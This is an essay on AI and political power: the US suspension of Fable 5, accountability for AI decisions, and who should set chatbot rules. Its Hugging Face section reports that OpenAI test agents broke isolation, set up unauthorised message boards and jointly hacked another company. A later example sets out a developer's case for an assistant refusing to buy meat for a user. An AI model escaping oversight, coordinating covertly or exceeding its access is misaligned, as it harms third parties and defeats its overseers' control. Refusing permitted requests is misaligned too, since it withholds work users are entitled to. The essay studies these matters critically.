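On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new AI model, Fable 5, for general use and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was testing Fable 5's availability every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm and got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

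The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

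The government, Anthropic and Amazon all had power over Fable 5's users, who had no comparable power over them. The government could order Anthropic to cut the users off, and Anthropic could have withdrawn the model without an order, as it can with all its models. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had supplied the report. S&P Global (2026) describes a congressional hearing in July at which Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, refused to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had also complained to the White House. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

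The government's record on Lazar's tests is mixed. Preventing cyberattacks is a good purpose, but it is doubtful that the order served it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter agreeing with Anthropic that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*.

The government did worst on the "how" test. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes an export restriction on one company, without the public consultation a new regulation requires. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg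 published it four days later. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

On the "who" test, an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what national security requires, but many of the users it cut off were foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department had the legal power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted foreigners from every country. The export rules also cover the "release" of technology, and someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the technology itself.

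One customer, Legion, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that AI moves too fast for a company to regain lost ground. A company suing for relief has good reason to describe its losses that way, and most users could keep using Anthropic's other models.

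Users who can go to court, and whose representatives can question the official responsible, are much better off than the kindly master's slave. But these remedies were slow. Legion sued 11 days after losing access, and the hearing took place after Fable 5 had returned. Anthropic attributes the settlement to its work with the government and Amazon. Users had no part in those talks, but the new filter that resulted also blocks more of their harmless requests during ordinary programming.

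Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release. He may never have to send another letter, since the companies have seen what one can do. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic had already cooperated with the government for nearly two years and says it wants to, so it is hard to tell how much the company offered freely and how much it offered because the government could impose controls again.

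Anthropic had itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create that process, and the Center for American Progress adds that any restriction should come with public disclosure and access to the courts. Users might still have lost Fable 5 for 19 days under such a law, but they would have known why and could have challenged the reasons.

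### Is a small risk a loss of freedom?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account of the kindly master. They think a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, and that the mere possibility of interference does not reduce it. They can still explain why most slaves with kind masters are unfree. Masters do change their minds, and a slave who must flatter his master to get permission to visit the town cannot both visit the town and speak honestly. But if the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, Carter and Kramer would say the slave was free to do as he liked.

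In their view, someone who depends on a private AI company with a 1% chance of cutting them off is freer, other things being equal, than someone who depends on an elected regulator with a 5% chance. Pettit would say this ignores who controls the risk. He writes that freedom requires "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" with almost no difficulty or penalty. If probability were all that mattered, a prisoner could make himself free by charming the guard into leaving the door open.

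Pettit seems right that the prisoner has not become free in every sense that matters, although some of what is still wrong may be his inferior position. But in most real cases, the two sides will agree that concentrated power reduces freedom. If a provider has a 2% chance each year of unfairly cutting off a particular user, and the years are independent, it has about a one in three chance of doing so within 20 years. Such probabilities are very hard to estimate when they depend on what a few officials or executives decide. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and the Cato Institute (2026) argues that the industry could not reasonably have expected it. A user who estimated the risk to Fable 5 on 11 June would probably have put it close to zero.

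Kolodny has a different objection. He argues that nobody could ever be free if freedom meant that others were unable to interfere arbitrarily. A man's neighbours could overpower him if enough of them joined together. The state can restrain them only while enough citizens, soldiers and officials cooperate, and those people could also join together against him, as could anyone added to guard him.

Republicans can reply that neighbours who have never discussed attacking anyone are not yet an agent with power over him. They would first have to organise, whereas a company or a ministry already has a chain of command and can act on one person's order. The reply is good, but it makes domination a matter of degree. A ruler who replaces 1,000 soldiers with ten operators dominates his subjects more than before, even if his intentions haven't changed.

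Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about inferiority. A master is a man's superior, whereas a crowd that might one day combine against him is not. If Kolodny is right, the case against concentrated power should rest more on social equality than on non-domination. That doesn't weaken the case much, because a few people who controlled the AI systems everyone else needs would be superior to everyone else in the way a master is.

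### Switching to another provider

Of these conditions, the one AI providers are least likely to meet today is that leaving is hard. Several companies offer models of similar quality, and a person who uses a chatbot to plan meals can switch to another in minutes. A provider that knows this has to treat its customers reasonably well. Competition therefore gives many people substantial protection against the whims of any one company.

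Being able to switch companies protects customers less from a government that can restrict all the companies. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to restrict its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so a customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI, its closest American rival, could have met the same obstacle. People can avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. They then don't need anyone's permission to keep using it, although they have to pay for the hardware and may have to accept a less capable model.

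Competition would also protect people less if one developer moved far ahead. A law firm could in theory switch to the second-best model, but it might then lose its clients to firms that used the best. To stay in business, it would have to accept whatever terms the leading developer set. Legion made a similar argument about falling behind while Fable 5 was unavailable.

### Rules instead of officials

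AI could also reduce arbitrary power. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) note in *Rule by Automation* that somebody has to apply the law. American police, for example, may stop and search people on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens chose that standard democratically and can complain afterwards, an individual officer still decides whom to search. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable under the right controls. Sparks and Jayaram disagree, and suspect that anyone the police have searched without consent will too.

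Some people would rather automate decisions than leave them to a person. They think a traffic-light camera, for example, cannot dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. It applies the same rule to every driver, drivers can learn the rule in advance, and nobody has to be polite to it.

Sparks and Jayaram accept that automated systems can be used to dominate people. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, and customers can neither influence nor contest it, the algorithm simply carries out the bankers' wishes. They think automation reduces domination when elected representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and those decisions depend only on factors that everyone can accept as relevant. Even a system that falls short of this could be better than an official who decides each case as he pleases, because people would at least know what to expect.

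The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports their argument, because a published rule about which security flaws justify withdrawing a model would have left officials less room to single out one company. But a traffic camera is a poor guide to what language models would do in government, because it applies one simple rule, while a language model has to interpret vague instructions, much as an official does. If Lazar is right that an AI system can itself hold power once it acts beyond anyone's effective control, it might also dominate people.

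Automation can also move discretion from individual officials to whoever can retrain the system. Citizens would no longer have to worry about an official's mood, but they would all depend on whoever held that power, and nobody could ask for a different official. Automating parking fines could well be worth that risk if citizens had the controls that Sparks and Jayaram demand, but automating police searches would be reckless if only the head of government controlled the system.

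Sparks and Jayaram also discuss an example by the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke. A mugger in a park could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but in a sexist society the law effectively protects only the man. Gädeke concludes that the mugger does not dominate the man, despite being stronger. If she is right, replacing officials with machines would do little for people whose complaints nobody takes seriously.

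### The benevolent guardian

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding, though he stressed that he was uncertain. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, writes that this sounds like a parent who provides for children and decides when they deserve a treat. He considers that close to a benevolent dictator.

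Suppose the guardian is wise and fair and will never change. It provides for everyone, protects them from dangerous uses of AI and interferes only when their interests require it. Carter and Kramer could object to that interference, but not to the guardian's unused power to interfere. The guardian would treat everyone alike, so no human would be superior to any other. Some relational egalitarians might then see no social hierarchy, unless they thought a machine could be somebody's superior.

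Sparrow argues that people would still be unfree under a superintelligence guaranteed never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it did want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. The objection from freedom does look weak here, because it rests on a wish that the superintelligence will never have. Many religious believers think that a perfectly good God could destroy them at any moment, and they don't regard themselves as slaves.

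Sparrow's practical reply is better. To guarantee the guardian's kindness, its makers would have to permanently set its idea of what is good for people. If that idea was wrong, or if people later wanted something else, nobody could correct it.

The objection from collective self-determination applies even if the guardian's makers got everything right. People could live comfortably under the guardian, but they would not decide together how to live. Human parents also decide a great deal for their children, but good parents prepare them to take over, while Barak's AI parent would have no reason to expect the people in its care to ever be ready for that.

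Barak thinks that no single company, government or AI system should be in charge, and that even a model with an excellent character cannot replace democracy. He takes the dangers of AI seriously, but points out that governments have often used real threats to take away freedom. Soviet spies did exist in the McCarthy period, as did terrorists in the years of mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, but Barak believes that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. These precedents are a good reason to distrust people who ask for emergency powers. They are less convincing when the danger could kill everyone, which neither spies nor terrorists threatened to do.

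People could perhaps answer the objection by choosing the guardian in a free vote and keeping the right to dismiss it, but the guardian was supposed to protect them from their own recklessness as well as from criminals and accidents, and a reckless majority could switch it off. If no majority could do so, the vote that installed it would be the last one that mattered. The generation that chose the guardian could agree to that, much as an alcoholic can ask a friend to lock the drinks cupboard and keep the key, but its grandchildren would be bound by a choice they had not made.

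## Who answers for decisions handed to AI

Nobody could make the benevolent guardian explain a decision, and it would face no consequences if the explanation was poor. Democracies try to make powerful people explain their decisions and face consequences for poor explanations, which is usually called accountability. Politicians use the word so freely that Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

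Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or company, and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has to report, explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

A company that publishes a safety report on its website is being transparent, but it is not yet accountable on this definition, because no particular body has to examine the report and the company doesn't have to answer anyone who does. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if it never does, because otherwise it is only passing on information. The consequences needn't be fines. A minister may have to resign, and an ombudsman with no power to punish anyone can still get people compensated.

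Accountability affects decisions before they are made, because an official who expects to defend a decision before a committee will usually take more care over it. When accountability weakens, people therefore lose some protection even from decisions that no committee would have examined.

### How each step can fail

Suppose a government uses one company's AI model to decide who gets a disability benefit, and the model wrongly rejects several thousand people. Before a parliamentary committee can hold anyone responsible, it has to find out that this happened. The company may treat the model's error rates as a commercial secret, and the ministry may not know them. When officials delegate claims to an AI system instead of deciding them themselves, they know only what they monitor.

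The committee then needs an explanation. An official can say why she rejected a claim, though she might lie or misremember. A neural network reaches its decision through calculations with billions of numbers, which nobody can yet fully translate into reasons. The committee could ask a language model to explain its answer, but the explanation it generates doesn't always match what produced the answer. This makes it hard for such a system to pass Lazar's "how" test, which requires explanations for people who want them.

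The committee needs experts independent of the company to judge the explanation. If only a few companies can afford to build the best models, many of the people who understand those models will work for one of those companies or hope to.

Finally, the consequences have to matter to the company. PPC Land (2026) reports that in a separate case about ChatGPT, Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $10,000 about every 30 seconds, so the threat depends on how many violations a court counts. Severe penalties can fail because governments are reluctant to impose them. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could hurt the economy. A government that ran its benefits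 system on one company's model would similarly hesitate to ban that company. Carvalho fears that the largest AI companies could even punish governments by denying a country access to applications it depends on.

All four steps have to work. If each has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all four work is about 41%. Fixing one step completely raises that only to 51%. Real failures are not independent, since secrecy makes every later step harder, but the calculation shows why a reform that fixes one step may achieve little.

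### Too many people to blame

Even a well-informed forum may not know whom to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Bovens describes how a policy crosses many desks, and how the people who shaped it have often left before anyone notices that it doesn't work. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable or blame whoever is at the top. It could also blame every member equally, but that would treat a director who ordered secret accounts like a statistician who only processed the data. Judging each person by their own contribution is fairest, and Thompson preferred it too, but it takes far more evidence than the other methods.

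The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programming errors contributed, but so did poor testing and the designers' decision to rely on software for safety checks that earlier machines performed in hardware. Nissenbaum thought accountability also suffered because people excused errors as inevitable bugs, blamed the computer, and let companies own software while disclaiming liability for it.

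Even more people are involved in a modern AI model. Some collect the data, others train the model, test it or write its instructions, and a customer may then use it for something none of them considered. If the disability model fails, each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it.

### When nobody foresaw the harm

Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have known what it would do. The maker of an ordinary lift can meet both conditions. But a machine that learns changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker and its operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody can then fairly be held responsible. This gap could arise even if one person had built and run the whole system,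 unlike the problem of many hands, where many people are at fault and it is hard to sort out who is responsible for what.

Several philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) argue that our ordinary ideas about responsibility are adequate for these machines. Somebody who knowingly releases an unpredictable system is responsible for taking that risk, even if he could not have predicted the particular accident. Similarly, a man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if he didn't know which child it would bite.

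Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. We can also demand an explanation or insist that somebody put things right. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) point out that if everyone involved took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame, and that this is no more puzzling than nobody being to blame when lightning burns down a careful family's house. They think the real worry is that people lack control over the machine.

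The critics seem right about most cases, including cases where a company knows that its models sometimes disobey. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, as it does with people who keep tigers. But to show that a company took an unreasonable risk, a court or other forum has to find out what its staff knew beforehand, and the evidence is usually on the company's own computers. A company can therefore be morally responsible for harm and still not be held to account.

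John Danaher (2022) thinks that some responsibility gaps would be welcome in tragic choices, where every option is terrible. A doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets the last ventilator may suffer over the decision for years, and a machine could spare her that. This argument is humane, but a head of government would no doubt also like to avoid responsibility for unpopular choices, and could say that the AI had decided.

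### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI could not inform anyone at first because it didn't know about the breach. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was under control and the FBI had heard about it.

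OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and agreed on 29 July to an investigation by METR, the independent evaluator, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack and divided the work among themselves, so the problem of many hands now applied to the software too.

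The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. It excluded the questions one would ask to find out whether people at OpenAI were at fault: how training had produced the behaviour, whether there was a broader pattern of similar incidents, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. It invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and let them question nine researchers. But it had deactivated the main model involved, a sensible precaution that also prevented anyone from testing how the model behaved in similar situations. According to The Decoder, METR thinks incident investigators need to be able to run such tests and to search training data for earlier cases.

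Most of the records were far too long for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have its model GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Some of the misbehaving agents had been copies of the same model. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but write that they cannot rule it out. This is a new way for investigators to lack independent expertise, because they depended on OpenAI's own AI to understand the evidence.

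OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected how they drafted and edited the report, although they stand by its substance.

State governments acted on their own initiative. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed in August with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information. California sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta,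 accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security. If he is right, there was no responsibility gap. The METR investigation partly supports his claim, because several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen an attack on another company, but it suggests that the agents' isolation was already in doubt.

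OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to reports it had published and safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI may be right that it is being treated unequally, but unless the developers all discovered the problem after the events in the lawsuit, it could have prepared for it.

The court is the first forum involved that could carry out all four steps. It can order OpenAI to produce documents, hear its explanation, give judgement and impose a remedy, and OpenAI cannot limit the court to seven questions. But Bonta filed his suit almost four months after the company announced the break-in, and he has yet to prove his allegations. He also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the extent of its violations, which would make it harder to choose a proportionate remedy.

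### Evidence that only the evaluator could read

METR spent much longer at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

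The public cannot check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

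An earlier example shows how omissions can affect what the public learns from a company. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

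The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

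METR seems willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had written that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In both reviews, Anthropic informed METR and explained itself, and METR gave its judgement. But METR can't fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model. Those who could, such as legislators and regulators, saw only what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

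### Auditors and subpoenas

On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

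These commitments mainly help with the first step, because an auditor can see records that a company would never publish. They could also improve judgement, if the auditors are experts who don't depend on the company. They help less with explanation, since an auditor with every file may still be unable to say why a model acted as it did. They also carry no penalties themselves. If a company ignores an auditor, the auditor can complain or resign, but somebody else has to act on the complaint.

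Who pays the auditors also matters. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that proved to be badly misleading. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developers they evaluate or depend on them financially. METR meets that standard by refusing payment, but six large companies probably cannot all find unpaid auditors.

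In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditing can achieve much yet. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. AI companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. The timetable has a similar weakness, since the companies must have auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

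The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to provide information and explain their conduct, rather than relying on voluntary commitments, and it can take them to court. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. But the FTC is using a power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, which is better suited to a case against a company that has misled its customers than to one against a company that has honestly described a reckless plan.

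### One owner to blame

On one view, concentrated power would improve accountability, because some of these difficulties might disappear if one person were in charge. Thousands of shareholders, engineers and officials can each blame somebody else, but everyone would know that the single owner of an AI company had made the decision or chosen the system that made it.

This is partly right. Blaming the person at the top is a common way around the problem of many hands, and prosecutors already do it. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names Altman in its title, and Florida has sued him personally. A single owner would also find it harder to claim that a colleague had overruled him.

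But even when everyone knows who made a decision, that person is answerable for it only if somebody can make them explain it and do something about a bad explanation. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the reign of William I, who required England's landowners in 1085 to report what they possessed. Everyone knew William had ordered the survey, but the landowners could not make him report to them.

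Concentration makes it easier for a court or other forum to decide whom to blame, but it can make the rest of the forum's work harder. A single owner has fewer partners who might reveal what happened, and if he has also replaced his staff with AI agents, there are fewer people to question. Wijk and colleagues could talk to nine researchers at OpenAI, but at a company of one man and his AI agents, they would have had to rely on him and the agents. The owner might also be rich enough to influence the laws a court would apply to him.

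A society can hold someone responsible without giving that person so much power. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each main part of the business. They can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Even if a bank has a million shareholders and a divided board, the regulator knows which manager is responsible if its lending system goes wrong.

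## Public decisions taken by private companies

A regulator may know which bank manager to fine for a decision without having established that the manager had any right to make it. Similarly, a stranger who repainted your front door while you were away would have had no right to do so, even if they gave excellent reasons for the colour and paid for any damage.

### Two phone makers and a pandemic

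Politics concerns the rules and conditions that people have to share. Lazar's "who" test is based on the idea that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them. The founder of a chess club can make its rules, because members who dislike them can play elsewhere. A company whose software determines how most people find news or work needs a better claim to authority than having written the software. If it has none, those people are not governing themselves, even if they like the results.

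Lazar's example is contact tracing. In the spring of 2020, governments wanted phone apps to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19, because people can't name the strangers they sat beside on a train. In one design, phones upload records of these encounters to a central database, which health officials can use to trace an outbreak. In the other, phones exchange random codes by Bluetooth, and each phone checks whether it has been near the phone of someone who later tested positive. The second design protects privacy better, but officials never learn who met whom.

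Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, jointly built a Bluetooth system for contact tracing that supported only the decentralised design. Governments could build apps without it, but those apps could not use Bluetooth reliably in the background. Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight, found that it detected only about 4% of nearby iPhones, and abandoned it in June. France asked Apple to relax its restrictions, and Apple refused.

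Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. He leaves open whether the companies weighed privacy and public health correctly. Perhaps they did, since hundreds of privacy researchers had warned against central databases.

In the companies' defence, they forced nobody to install an app, and they protected citizens from governments that might have misused the data. Parliaments could have passed laws ordering Apple to open up its phones, but few countries could have forced a foreign company to redesign its software in the middle of a pandemic. People who were glad of the protection were also lucky, because the companies could have used the same control over phones to favour a central database, and no voter could have removed them for it.

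Public bodies sometimes hand decisions to private companies. Northpointe sold American courts a program called COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One definition of fairness requires a given score to mean the same risk for black and white defendants, and another requires defendants who would not reoffend to be equally likely to get a high score whatever their race. If the two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can meet both definitions. Lazar points out that influencing bail decisions across several jurisdictions once required going through legislatures and courts, but Northpointe's chief executive could do it by choosing a definition of fairness.

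### Who writes a chatbot's rules

Frontier developers make choices like this whenever they write rules for how their models behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Many of these rules are as private a matter as a newspaper's house style, but rules about how a chatbot should answer questions on abortion, or what it should do when a user seems to be planning a crime, affect how a whole society argues and polices itself.

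Developers have sometimes asked the public to help decide how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles. It later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

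In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) call such efforts respectable but write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that invites suggestions still sets the agenda and decides where suggestions are welcome. The 1,000 Americans could not make Anthropic adopt the principles it left out. *Power to the People?* (2022) broadly favours public participation in AI, but it also warns that exercises run by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

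Public bodies can also consult people without giving them any control. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that government agencies have become very good at using workshops and hearings to document what communities think about AI, without letting those views limit what the agencies do.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that citizens help write and interpret the constitutions that AI models follow. This would give people more than an advisory role if the law required developers to follow the result. Someone would also have to decide which citizens take part. A constitution written by Americans would apply to users in Kenya, who might see little difference between rules set by American voters and rules set by an American company.

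### Whether to build it at all

Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, think the debate about rules skips the earlier question of whether people want AGI at all. A few people at very few companies are making that choice for everyone. Lazar and Pascal don't believe a company's board can represent everyone whose life AGI would change, and they expect investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars to set the agenda whatever the company's legal structure. They want public oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

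Societies have managed to restrain human cloning, but this is weak evidence that they could restrain AGI, because a country that gives up cloning loses little, while one that gives up AGI may fear losing a war. A vote in one democracy would not stop developers elsewhere. This is a reason to seek an international agreement, but it gives AI companies no new authority to decide for the public.

AI companies have announced in advance that they mean to build something that could do everyone's job. The inventors of the printing press and the internet made no such announcement, though the public didn't vote on those technologies either. Companies that tell investors they will transform civilisation have little basis for telling voters that this is an ordinary business decision.

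*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader theory of what the public is entitled to, power-sharing liberalism, which draws on the work of the political philosopher Danielle Allen. The theory starts from the claim that technology should advance human flourishing, which requires that people direct their own lives. Since everyone lives under society's rules, people can direct their own lives only if they have a share in making those rules. They also need an economy that gives them a productive role as well as an income.

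Most regulation protects what Allen and colleagues call negative liberties, such as privacy, property and freedom of expression. They want equal protection for positive liberties, such as voting, standing for office and helping to run one's community. They trace the risk-based approach of laws like the EU's AI Act to rules for medical and behavioural experiments, which mainly addressed harm to individuals. A regulator taking that approach would look for racial bias in a program that advises judges on bail. Allen and colleagues would also worry about judges gradually leaving their decisions to the program, which could weaken the courts even if the program were unbiased.

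The claim that people need democracy to flourish is open to doubt, since many live well without an interest in politics. But Allen and colleagues need only claim that people should have the opportunity to take part in public decisions, and the public doesn't have that opportunity when an AI company makes them.

### When a refusal becomes coercion

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for letting the people an AI system affects determine its values, rather than leaving the decision to experts in ethics. Reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether moral questions have right answers, so the experts cannot prove that their rules are correct. A democratic procedure might supply the missing justification, because it would at least give everyone a say.

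Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising complaint is that the developer is coercing you through the assistant. To turn this into an argument for democracy, they write, advocates must show four things:

1. A model's rules can really coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
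4. Rule by experts could not prevent it.

Coercion, like domination on Lovett's account, depends on how hard it is to leave. If you can use another assistant or go to a butcher, you are no more coerced than a vegan supermarket's customers are.

The second point is difficult because experts have methods for acting under moral uncertainty. One is to score each option under each moral view, weight the scores by how likely each view is to be true, and choose the option with the highest total. Say the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, and scores helping you buy it at −10 if so. If buying meat is fine, refusing you is a minor insult, scored at −2. Helping then scores −3 (30% of −10) and refusing scores −1.4 (70% of −2), so the assistant refuses, even though the developer thinks buying meat is probably fine. This gives some reason for the refusal, but you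 might object that the developer chose all the numbers.

A vote needs rules about who votes and how, and people could reject those rules too. And people who disagree deeply might agree only on principles too vague to guide a model, so somebody would have to fill in the details without their consent.

Steingrüber and Baum don't rank the four, but the last seems the hardest to defend on their account. Experts could prevent coercion without a public vote on any AI system's values, by making sure that people can always choose among several systems with different values. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

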